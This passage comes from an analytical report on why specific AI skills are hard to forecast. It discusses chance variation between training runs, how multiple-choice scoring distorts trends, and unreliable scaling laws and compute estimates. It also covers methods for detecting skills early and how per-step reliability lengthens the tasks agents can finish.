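The developer would most likely report that the skill emerges at size 4 or 8, but has a one-in-four chance of seeing it at a smaller size. Even a developer who succeeds at size 4 has a 30 per cent chance of failing at size 8. In the counting task, making the models wider lowered the share of successful runs over part of the range, so the average score fell while the successful runs kept improving.

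This result is awkward for both sides of the dispute. If the jump were a metric artifact, a continuous measure should have removed it, but it did not. Some smaller models also had the skill already, so it was possible below the size at which it seemed to emerge. This is a problem for Wei and colleagues' definition, which assumes that all models of one size are alike.

The repeated sampling that Hu and colleagues used can't reveal this kind of chance, because 100,000 attempts by a model from the failed group all come from the same parameters. If 5 per cent of training runs acquire a skill, it would take 59 separate runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

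### The same pattern in language models

Training large language models from scratch 80 times was too expensive for Zhao and colleagues, so they randomized parts of existing ones. They took two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers. They then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and practice questions for MMLU. They report 80 such restarts for each mixture in the main text, but only 20 for the larger model in an appendix.

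When practice questions made up 5 per cent of the training data, most of the smaller models scored close to zero on MMLU. At 10 per cent they split into two groups, one still near zero and the other scoring 25 per cent or above. Once the share exceeded 20 per cent, all 80 scored around or above the guessing level. The larger model did so consistently with only 10 per cent. Adding practice questions thus had much the same effect as making the model larger.

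The split also appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers. For the smaller model at 10 per cent, Zhao and colleagues applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the best-fitting distribution with a single peak. A distribution with a single peak would produce a departure that large less than once in a thousand times. On some mixtures the loss separated groups of poor models that accuracy did not distinguish. The ordinary training loss, however, had one smooth peak, so nobody could have used it to tell which runs had failed.

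This experiment shows that chance can decide whether a real language model relearns a simple skill, but not that it decides whether a new model understands law or medicine. A score near zero, far below the guessing level, means that a model was not producing valid answers. The two groups differ mainly in whether the model had relearned the format, and even the better group recovered only some of the original model's knowledge. Erasing two layers of a finished model is also a poor substitute for training a new one from scratch.

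One experiment tested something closer to understanding by training models from scratch to turn English statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", moving the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary gives the same correct question. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only moving the main clause's auxiliary works. The questions used in training all came from the first kind of sentence, so they fitted both rules. Zhao and colleagues varied the other training sentences, which might favour one rule or the other. When 90 per cent of those sentences favoured the correct rule, three-layer models all clustered around 70 per cent accuracy on the second kind of sentence. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they consistently chose the wrong verb. Both groups of six-layer models would score the same on test questions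 like those used in training.

### What changes inside the network

Researchers had seen sudden learning before the argument about scale began. In grokking, a small network memorises its training problems and, much later, starts to solve new ones. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. They form within a short period of training, during which the model also gets sharply better at learning from examples in its prompt.

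Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for a similar mechanism behind the differences between seeds. They used Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters with ten seeds each. They tested the models on four tasks: repeating a string of numbers, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people in a sentence is the recipient. For each task, they used one prompt and searched for the first saved copy in which the model's most likely next token was correct.

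On the number string, all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, while some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned earlier on average, but the timing varied from seed to seed. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. For most of training, copies are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens (0.7 per cent of the run).

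The researchers then compared the last copy before a jump with the first copy after it. They recorded how each attention head in the later copy distributed its attention over the prompt, and imposed that pattern on the same head in the earlier copy. Doing this for the 16 heads with the largest individual effects recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier copy could already do nearly everything the task needed once it attended to the right tokens. No single head was sufficient. For instance, repeating the numbers required one head that attended to the previous token and another that did the copying.

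Some of the recovery was to be expected, since the researchers picked the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they were explaining. It is reassuring that in the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of important heads for different prompts overlapped nearly five times as much as random sets would.

Baherwani and colleagues built an artificial task to study why attention is learned so suddenly. The model sees 16 random bits and must produce 16 more, each of which depends on whether three particular input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The model isn't told which three. The loss stayed flat for long periods between sudden drops. In the one drop the researchers examined closely, two attention heads had jointly located the inputs for one output bit. When the researchers nudged the heads towards the right inputs, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. With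 32 bits and no such help, models learned only the simplest patterns within 10,000 training steps.

In this task, performance stays flat while the model searches for the three relevant bits, because finding two of them gives no better prediction than finding none. Partial credit could not have shown progress, because the model's outputs did not improve during the search. In a second artificial task, longer inputs made the search longer, and a model that had 512 cells to read at each stage made no progress. Real skills that depend on connecting distant parts of a long input, such as tracing a flaw through a large program, might behave in the same way, but nobody has shown that they do.

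Smooth scaling laws are compatible with these jumps. Baherwani and colleagues favour the view that a model learns many small skills abruptly, each at its own time, and that the average loss falls smoothly because there are so many of them. In their own results, even on one task, the jump came at different times for different prompts, so a test with hundreds of prompts would have shown a gentler rise.

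### From small models to frontier models

The Pythia models in this study are thousands of times smaller than GPT-3's successors are likely to be, and current models do all four of its tasks without difficulty. Baherwani and colleagues say they don't know whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated skills. The limited evidence from bigger or broader tests suggests that luck has a modest effect on averages. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues examined the same 50 Pythia runs on standard benchmarks and found only two outliers, both runs in which the loss had spiked during training. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 for three seeds at 3 billion parameters.

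But models can have different skills even when their average score is stable. When van der Wal and colleagues compared individual answers from runs with different seeds, agreement was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models with the same overall score often got different questions right. This matters for military uses, where the concern may be one narrow skill, such as exploiting a particular class of software flaw, that a broad benchmark does little to measure.

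There is little evidence at larger scales. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, but the saved copies are not public. *LLM360 K2* (2025), an account of an open 65-billion-parameter model, describes questions on which an ability seemed to appear late in training, and others on which one seemed to disappear. The developers call these findings preliminary. They had only one run, and they picked out the questions with the biggest late gains. Selecting questions this way would turn up some apparent jumps even if scores only fluctuated. Nobody outside the companies that train the most expensive models can say what a second run would have produced, and the companies have little reason to pay for one.

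Each training run is one random draw, and this is the part of the argument most likely to carry over. A frontier model's lack of a skill is therefore weak evidence that models of its size can't learn it. Suppose 45 per cent of runs at that size would succeed. One developer then has a 55 per cent chance of missing the skill, but three developers have only a 17 per cent chance of all missing it if their results are independent. They probably aren't fully independent, since the developers train on much of the same text. Still, failure by several developers should reassure an analyst more than failure by one, and it makes sense to forecast such a skill as a probability per model release.

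Chance should matter most for skills near the limit of what current models can learn. In the experiments on addition and MMLU, success became more common as models grew, so the next generation may reliably learn a skill that current models learn only sometimes. But the grammar experiment shows that larger models can instead settle firmly on the wrong rule when the data allow it.

It is much less clear how far later training evens out chance differences from initial training. Developers of frontier models follow initial training with extensive fine-tuning and practice on chosen tasks. If a model lacks a skill they want, they can add data for it, and the Qwen experiment suggests that a moderate amount can turn a skill that most runs miss into one that all runs acquire. That would make commercially valuable skills, such as programming, appear more reliably than the seed experiments imply. Skills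 that no developer tests for would not be corrected in this way, and they are the most likely to surprise an analyst.

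## Why smooth curves often fail to forecast a particular skill

As models grow, the probability they give to the right answer can rise steadily while the answer they pick changes from right to wrong and back. This can happen without a threshold in the loss or chance variation in training. A forecaster with a smooth curve still has to convert it into the score that matters and know how far along the curve the next model will be.

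### Wrong answers and multiple-choice scores

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined the four steps in calculating a multiple-choice score to see where the score's link with scale weakens. They tested five families of open models, with 70 million to 13 billion parameters, on twelve well-known benchmarks.

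1. The model gives the right option a log-probability, which is the loss on that option with the sign reversed.
2. Exponentiating this gives a probability, $p_{\text{right}} = e^{-L}$. The remaining probability goes to everything else the model might have written, including the other options.
3. The scorer ignores everything except the listed options and works out the right option's share of their total:

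$$r = \frac{p_{\text{right}}}{\sum_i p_i}$$

4. The model earns a point if the right option has the largest share.

For each question, the researchers measured the correlation between training compute and the result of each step across the models in a family. The correlation equals 1 if more compute always brings a better result. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90 per cent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. The second step made no difference, because exponentiating doesn't change the order of the models. At the third step, where the wrong options enter the calculation, only 40 per cent of questions had a correlation that high. Converting the shares into right or wrong answers lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

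Here is an invented question with four options, on which the right option's probability doubles from each model to the next:

| Model | Right option | Wrong option A | Wrong option B | Wrong option C | Right option's share | Brier score | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 48% | 0.39 | Right |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 34% | 0.71 | Wrong |
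| Large | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 57% | 0.31 | Right |

The loss on the right option falls in equal steps, from 2.30 to 1.61 to 0.92. But the medium model gets the question wrong because option A gained even more probability than the right answer. Option A might be a common misconception that models pick up from their training text before they learn why it is wrong. A forecaster who extrapolated the loss would have predicted the loss perfectly but had no warning of the mistake.

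The Brier score can make a curve smoother without making it easier to extrapolate. It gets worse and then better, just as the answers do, because it also depends on the wrong options. Schaeffer and his co-authors used it in 2023 to make jumps disappear, but in the later study it did not restore the correlations lost at the third step.

If the right option's probability exceeds 0.5, which corresponds to a loss below 0.69, no other option can beat it. With four options, a probability below 0.25 guarantees a wrong answer. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a right option with a probability of 0.4. The model is right if the other three options split the remainder equally, but wrong if one of them gets it all. Models that are only beginning to acquire a skill will often be in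 this range.

The probabilities of the wrong options tended to rise with compute, along with that of the right option, so each may have a trend that a forecaster could extrapolate. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole test, because a shift of probability between two wrong options matters only if one of them is close to beating the right answer.

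The method itself causes part of the last drop in correlation. Even if models get a question wrong up to some size and right above it, a right-or-wrong score can't follow compute closely, because it takes only two values. With many models, the highest rank correlation it can reach is $\sqrt{3u(1-u)}$, where $u$ is the fraction of models that answer correctly. That is 0.87 if half of them do and 0.52 if one in ten does. This limit doesn't affect the fall from 90 to 40 per cent, because the measures before and after it are both continuous. That fall is therefore the stronger evidence, although it comes from correlations among existing models and not from failed forecasts.

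The multiple-choice result doesn't carry over directly to open-ended work such as writing an exploit, where the model isn't given a list of answers. If a model samples its output at the probabilities it assigns, its chance of producing a particular exploit depends only on the probabilities of the tokens in that exploit. This is one reason why Hu and colleagues got such regular curves from repeated sampling. If the user instead sets the model to pick the most probable token every time, a single more probable wrong token can block the right one on every attempt.

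### How many tasks follow a trend

Many researchers try to predict test scores from loss, since loss is the quantity they can forecast. In the best case, the score $y$ follows a simple curve

$$y = a\,e^{cL} + b$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants fitted to small models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this works. They went back to 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested models of different sizes the year before, and found that 18 of them, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably.

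They sorted the other 28 tasks into five groups. In one group, scores fell as the models got better at predicting text. In three others, scores changed direction, were too noisy to extrapolate, or showed no trend. On the "breakthrough" tasks in the fifth group, scores stayed low and then rose steeply.

The 39 per cent figure applies to one collection of tasks and to models that are small by current standards. It would probably be higher with a wider range of models. In separate experiments, scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend, but only because the models' losses were too close together. The trend was easier to see in Gadre and colleagues' models, which covered a wider range. But forecasters can't add larger models that don't exist yet, and with only smaller models they can't distinguish a task with no trend from a breakthrough task before its breakthrough.

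Small differences in procedure can also change the shape of a curve. Two research groups trained models on C4, a large collection of web text, and tested them on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. As the loss improved, one group's scores rose and fell while the other's followed a clean trend. The groups differed in details such as model architecture, task wording and the number of answer choices. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared the groups' results on ten shared tasks and showed three on which the trends differed.

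The text used to measure loss also matters. When the researchers measured loss on C4, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, another large collection of text, followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. When they measured loss on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to do much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which training text looked better. An analyst comparing American and Chinese models this way could find either country's models ahead, depending on the text used to measure loss.

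Averages are easier to predict than individual results, as Ganguli and colleagues illustrate by comparison with the weather. Gadre and colleagues found clearer trends in the combined results of dozens of benchmarks than in individual tasks. The same experiments can therefore support a fairly confident forecast of general ability but only a poor one of a particular skill.

### Errors in the curve itself

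Forecasts of loss are more reliable than forecasts of skills, but they are still easy to get wrong. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, conclude that poorly tuned hyperparameters are the main reason scaling laws fitted to small models so often fail. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before each training run, such as how strongly to adjust the model after each batch of text. The researchers fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on one with 268 million.

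With 4 combinations of settings tried at each model size, no scaling law was visible. With 16 the law was too noisy to estimate, and with 64 it was clear but extrapolated badly. It became accurate only with 256. Small models need this much searching because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Someone who tries four random combinations therefore has a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one that good for the smaller model and a 73 per cent chance for the larger.

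Uneven tuning can bias a forecast as well as add noise to it. Badly tuned small models score lower than they would with good tuning, so a line drawn from them to better-tuned large models will tend to be too steep and overestimate the gain from the next increase in scale. An outsider who assembles a curve from published results usually can't tell how carefully each developer tuned its models.

Extrapolating a long way remains a problem even with good tuning. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the same law to several independent samples of runs, the fits agreed near the data and diverged further out. The main cause was the floor in the formula, which is hard to estimate from small models because their results are so far above it.

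The following two invented laws show how much this can matter, with compute $C$ measured in multiples of the smallest run:

$$L_1(C) = 1.5 + 2.5\,C^{-0.100}, \qquad L_2(C) = 1.8 + 2.2\,C^{-0.118}$$

From $C = 1$ to $C = 100$, the losses predicted by the two laws never differ by more than 0.01, a gap that noise in a few runs could easily hide. Suppose that a skill appears when the loss falls to 2.2, as in Du and colleagues' experiments on exam questions. Under the first law, the loss reaches 2.2 at about 340,000 times the compute of the smallest run, and under the second at about 1.9 million times. The forecasts differ by a factor of more than five, even though both laws fit the data equally well.

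The researchers ran into a real case when they compared two positions for a network's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside it within a steady range. One design, post-norm, seemed to overtake the other at sizes beyond those tested if each had its own floor, but the other stayed ahead if both shared the same floor. They preferred the other design, partly because it did better at sizes close to those tested, where the laws are most reliable.

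Lourie, Cho and colleagues are more optimistic about using small models to choose between designs. They rely on evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities as long as the training data stay the same. A developer can therefore pick the design with the lower loss, even if nobody can predict what abilities it will have. This relationship no longer holds when the data change. Companies change their data all the time, and a rival's data will differ from anything an analyst has seen.

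### Why training compute no longer locates a model

A forecaster can get a date from a curve only by knowing where next year's models will fall on it. For years, training compute seemed a good enough guide, because it grew steadily and outsiders could estimate it from a company's chips and spending. Relying on compute is now much harder to defend. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years (Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

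The same day, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who worked on the same study, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He added that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute. Such an overestimate puts the current model too far along the compute axis and makes a given skill seem to need more compute than it does. McCandlish also warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss some highly capable models, and Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10²⁵.

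One remedy is to adjust compute for progress in software, meaning better algorithms and data. If software makes training $g$ times as efficient each year, a model trained with compute $C$ after $t$ years is as capable as one that would have needed

$$C_{\text{eff}} = g^{t}\,C$$

with the original methods. Researchers call this effective compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate of improvement by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale, which lets them compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch AI's summary of that work puts the gain at about sixfold a year.

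The uncertainty is very large. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, surveys estimates that range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. If a skill requires 10²⁵ FLOP today, these rates give very different answers for two years' time:

| Software gain per year | Compute needed after two years |
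|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6 times | 2.8×10²³ FLOP |
| 10 times | 1×10²³ FLOP |
| 50 times | 4×10²¹ FLOP |

If the compute needed for the skill falls sixfold a year, a developer would need slightly less than OpenAI used for GPT-3. If it falls fiftyfold a year, a developer would need about a seventieth of that amount. This range is too wide to be much help to an analyst who wants to know which states or groups could train such a model.

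The formula also assumes that software improvements help every developer equally. The Epoch AI essay describes experiments in which the advantage of Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, over an older type grew from 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3×10¹⁶. If that pattern holds at larger scales, developers who train small models gain less from the same improvements, and the table makes the skill look easier for them to reach than it is. The experiments were tiny, though, and the study behind them extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. The essay also suggests that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may really be better data, which a rival may find harder to copy than a published technique.

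Existing estimates also mostly leave out improvements in post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow initial training on text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards it for success. Companies publish too little about how much compute they use for this for anyone to work out a reliable trend.

### Using loss as the axis instead

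If compute has become a poor guide, a forecaster could plot skills directly against loss, as Du and colleagues did. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms and data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that companies track log-perplexity, another name for loss, and use it to set shared safety standards. To support the proposal, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

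Pretraining loss fell steadily for several years, then began to fall much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, had a loss of about 0.876. Reaching 0.70 from there would take eight years at the earlier rate but less than 14 months at the later one. An analyst who extended the trend at the end of 2025 would have had three years of consistent data, but the forecast would soon have been wrong.

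The acceleration may be smaller than it looks. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration. But even a perfect forecast of loss would have missed much of what happened between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing that loss barely changed in those three years, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from post-training and the shift to models that reason at length before they answer.

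This is Kaplan's main objection too. Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after initial training, but points out that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. The Japanese site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists some of the figures in Kaplan's article, which set loss beside an index of general capability:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
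| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by more than 15 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but ranks third. Anthropic's models differ less, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 at almost equal loss. An outsider therefore can't infer a finished product's skills from its loss. This is consistent with the findings of Du and colleagues, who compared models with the same training data and no reinforcement learning.

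Comparisons between companies are harder still. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic also splits text into many more tokens per word. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's loss per token looks lower even if its models are no better. According to oaoage, Kaplan says only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

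The deeper problem is knowing which skills will appear at which loss. OpenAI has the most data on its own models, and Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. But in the passage that Davidmanheim quotes, he adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss in the past. That is slightly overstated, given the forecasts by Hu and colleagues, though those covered only small models and specific tests.

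### Seeing a skill before it appears

A better approach for a particular skill is to look for early signs of it in models that seem to lack it. Researchers have developed three main ways of doing this. Hu and colleagues' method of repeated sampling needs the fewest assumptions, because it measures the success rate itself. Its limits so far are short extrapolations and tasks that a computer can check. How much warning it gives depends on how steeply the skill improves, and this follows from the formula for exact match. If the success rate is $s_1$ for a model of size $N_1$ and $s_2$ for a model of size $N_2$, then

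$$\frac{N_2}{N_1} = \left(\frac{\ln s_1}{\ln s_2}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Going from 100 attempts to 100,000 lowers the smallest success rate a test can detect from 1 per cent to one in 100,000, and the ratio of the logarithms of these rates is 2.5. For a skill with an exponent of 0.34, the larger test would detect the first successes in a model about 15 times smaller. With the exponent of 0.93 that fits GPT-3's addition, the model would be only 2.7 times smaller. Neighbouring models in a family often differ in size by more than that, so a thousandfold increase in testing might still give no warning. Repeated sampling therefore works best for skills with low exponents, which improve more gradually with model size and would have surprised a forecaster least.

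Repeated attempts are also expensive for longer tasks. At one dollar per attempt, 100,000 attempts at a single hacking exercise would cost 100,000 dollars, and a useful test needs many exercises. A larger reasoning budget per attempt raises the cost and changes the success rate.

Fine-tuning can give more warning from fewer attempts. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) take models that do no better than chance on a task when shown only a few examples, and fine-tune them on different amounts of data from that task. With more data, scores begin to rise at smaller model sizes. The researchers fit a curve to this shift and extrapolate it to the case of a few examples and no fine-tuning, to predict the size at which ordinary models will acquire the skill.

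In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' results on MMLU, models fine-tuned on 6,400 practice questions needed ten times as much compute before their scores began to rise as models fine-tuned on 64,000. A forecaster who assumed another tenfold increase for the next tenfold cut, to 640 questions, would have predicted 5.6×10²² FLOP. That is more than four times what models with no practice turned out to need. The benefit of fine-tuning levels off when there is little data, and the forecast depends on how well the fitted curve captures that levelling off.

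Snell and colleagues tested their method on MMLU and three other benchmarks on which large open models had already shown a jump. In some cases, they could predict from small models whether models with up to four times the compute would have the skill. That is an advance on extrapolating from a series of zero scores, but four times the compute is a short range. If software improves sixfold a year, developers gain the equivalent of that much compute in about nine months without buying more chips.

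The method also requires access to a model's weights and a supply of solved examples. Such examples exist for many software vulnerabilities but are scarce for operational planning, where they may be classified and experts may disagree about which plans were good. If fine-tuning succeeds on a dangerous skill, the evaluator has created a model with that skill and must keep that model secure.

The third approach avoids training altogether. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the benchmark scores of about 100 public models. These scores rise and fall together to such an extent that a few numbers summarise most of the differences between models. If $S_m$ stands for those numbers for model $m$, and $C_m$ for its training compute, the method assumes that

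$$S_m = \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad y_m = \sigma(\beta^{\top} S_m + b)$$

In the first equation, each model family $f$ turns compute into general capability with its own efficiency. The second turns general capability into a score $y_m$ on the task of interest, through an S-shaped function $\sigma$ that starts near 0 and levels off near 1. A forecaster fits the second equation to weaker models and uses it to predict the scores of stronger ones.

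Lourie, Hu and Cho describe this method as one of several attempts to find a substitute for scale. It partly solves the problem of the horizontal axis, because the second equation doesn't require a model's compute. Ruan and colleagues found that several abilities others had called emergent followed a smooth S-shaped curve and could be predicted from smaller models. They also used GPT-4's scores on simpler tests to predict how well it would do as an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps. An analyst could use the same method to estimate a foreign model's abilities from the ordinary benchmark results its developer publishes.

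Fitting an S-shaped curve to the scores of existing models can forecast a skill only if some of the weaker models have already begun to improve on the task. When every score is near zero, many different curves fit equally well, and each predicts a different start for the steep part. The method also assumes that benchmarks will relate to one another in new models as they did in old ones. Reinforcement learning may already have changed this by improving skills that software can check, such as mathematics and programming, faster than the rest. If so, a curve fitted to older models could underestimate newer models' ability to write exploits and overestimate their ability to plan a campaign.

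To forecast a date, a forecaster also has to predict $S_m$ for models that do not exist yet. The single scale that Ho and colleagues built suits this because its trend covers years of models and does not depend on an assumption about compute. Extending that trend gives an expected level of general ability for a given year, which Epoch AI calls a "naive forecast" of future capabilities. The second equation can turn that level into a score for one skill. The errors of both steps add up, and the score is only as reliable as the curve for that skill, which the forecaster fitted to a handful of early successes.

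## How small gains per step lengthen the tasks a model can finish

A mistake at any stage can spoil a long job in cyber operations, staff work or research, so the length of job an agent can finish matters. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, time horizons have recently been doubling every few months.

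### From reliability to length

Take a job with $n$ steps, in which the agent gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and a single mistake ruins everything. The agent finishes with probability $p^n$, the formula for exact match with steps in place of tokens. Setting the success rate to one half and solving for the length gives

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = 1 - p$$

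where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate per step.

| Chance of getting each step right | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Success on a 100-step job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 | 2 | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 14 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 0.995 | 138 | 45 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 90% |

Halving the error rate per step doubles the length of the tasks a model can finish, whether reliability goes from 0.90 to 0.95 or from 0.99 to 0.995. On a test of single steps, the second improvement would raise the score by only half a percentage point and would be easy to overlook. Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, therefore argue that tests of short tasks can make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't.

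The last column shows the same improvement as a jump. As the per-step success rate rises from 0.95 to 0.995, a 100-step job goes from almost certain to fail to more likely than not to succeed, while the length of job the agent can manage doubles steadily. The jump would surprise an analyst who had tracked only the 100-step job and not the manageable length.

How fast the length grows depends on how errors fall. If they halve every $\tau$ months, the length grows exponentially and doubles every $\tau$ months. If they fall in a straight line and would reach zero at time $T$, it grows faster than exponentially:

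$$n_{50}(t) \approx \frac{0.69}{\varepsilon_0}\,2^{t/\tau} \qquad \text{or} \qquad n_{50}(t) \approx \frac{0.69}{\varepsilon_0\,(1 - t/T)}$$

The second curve is a hyperbola, which has no upper limit as $t$ approaches $T$. In this invented example, both error rates start at 10 per cent and fall to 8 per cent in the first year:

| Year | Error rate, falling by a fifth each year | Steps at 50% success | Error rate, falling by 2 points each year | Steps at 50% success |
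|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 6.6 | 10% | 6.6 |
| 1 | 8% | 8.3 | 8% | 8.3 |
| 2 | 6.4% | 10.5 | 6% | 11.2 |
| 3 | 5.1% | 13.2 | 4% | 17.0 |
| 4 | 4.1% | 16.6 | 2% | 34.3 |
| 5 | 3.3% | 20.8 | 0% | No limit |

After two years the task lengths differ by only 7 per cent, well within the noise of any real test, but after four years one is double the other. Some errors will probably remain, if only because of ambiguous instructions or faulty tools. If the error rate can't fall below 0.1 per cent, the length levels off at about 693 steps on either path.

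### Recovering from mistakes, and repeating them

Real agents can catch some of their errors. If an agent repairs a share $c$ of them, only the rest are fatal, and the length becomes roughly $0.69/[\varepsilon(1-c)]$. An agent that gets 5 per cent of steps wrong can manage 14 steps if it repairs none of its errors, 69 if it repairs four in five, and 138 if it repairs nine in ten. Its first-try accuracy is the same in all three cases, so a test of single steps would not detect any of the improvement. A model could learn to check its work fairly suddenly, so this seems to be one of the likelier ways for a real jump to occur in long tasks.

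For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's time horizon, Kwa and colleagues (2025) read records of failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and by a newer model. They found signs that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating an action that had failed. Agents still struggled where feedback was unclear or they had to seek out information. The ability to recover from mistakes should therefore help more with an exploit that visibly fails than with an operational plan whose flaw shows only when someone carries it out.

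Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues had models look up the numbers assigned to certain words and keep a running total. They supplied both the plan and the facts, so the models could only go wrong in execution. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more errors when the text they were working from contained their earlier ones. Larger models got further through the task but were no less prone to this effect. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

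The same step can be harder for a model when it is part of a longer task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ruiqi Zhao ran four experiments with two open reasoning models, comparing each task with a version that had twice as many steps. Accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared, was lower in the longer version every time. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. A two-hour task may therefore be harder than two one-hour tasks in a row, and halving the error rate on short tasks may not quite double the length of task a model can finish.

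### How METR measures length

Nobody can count the steps in most real work, so METR measures a task's length by the time people need to finish it. Its testers are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid timings for 29 per cent of the 228 tasks in the suite it used for most of 2026, and relied on an expert's estimate for those. Each model attempts each task several times, and software marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

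METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time $t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The chance is one half when $t = h$, so $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon. The slope $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50 per cent and 15 minutes at 80 per cent, which implies a slope of about 1.

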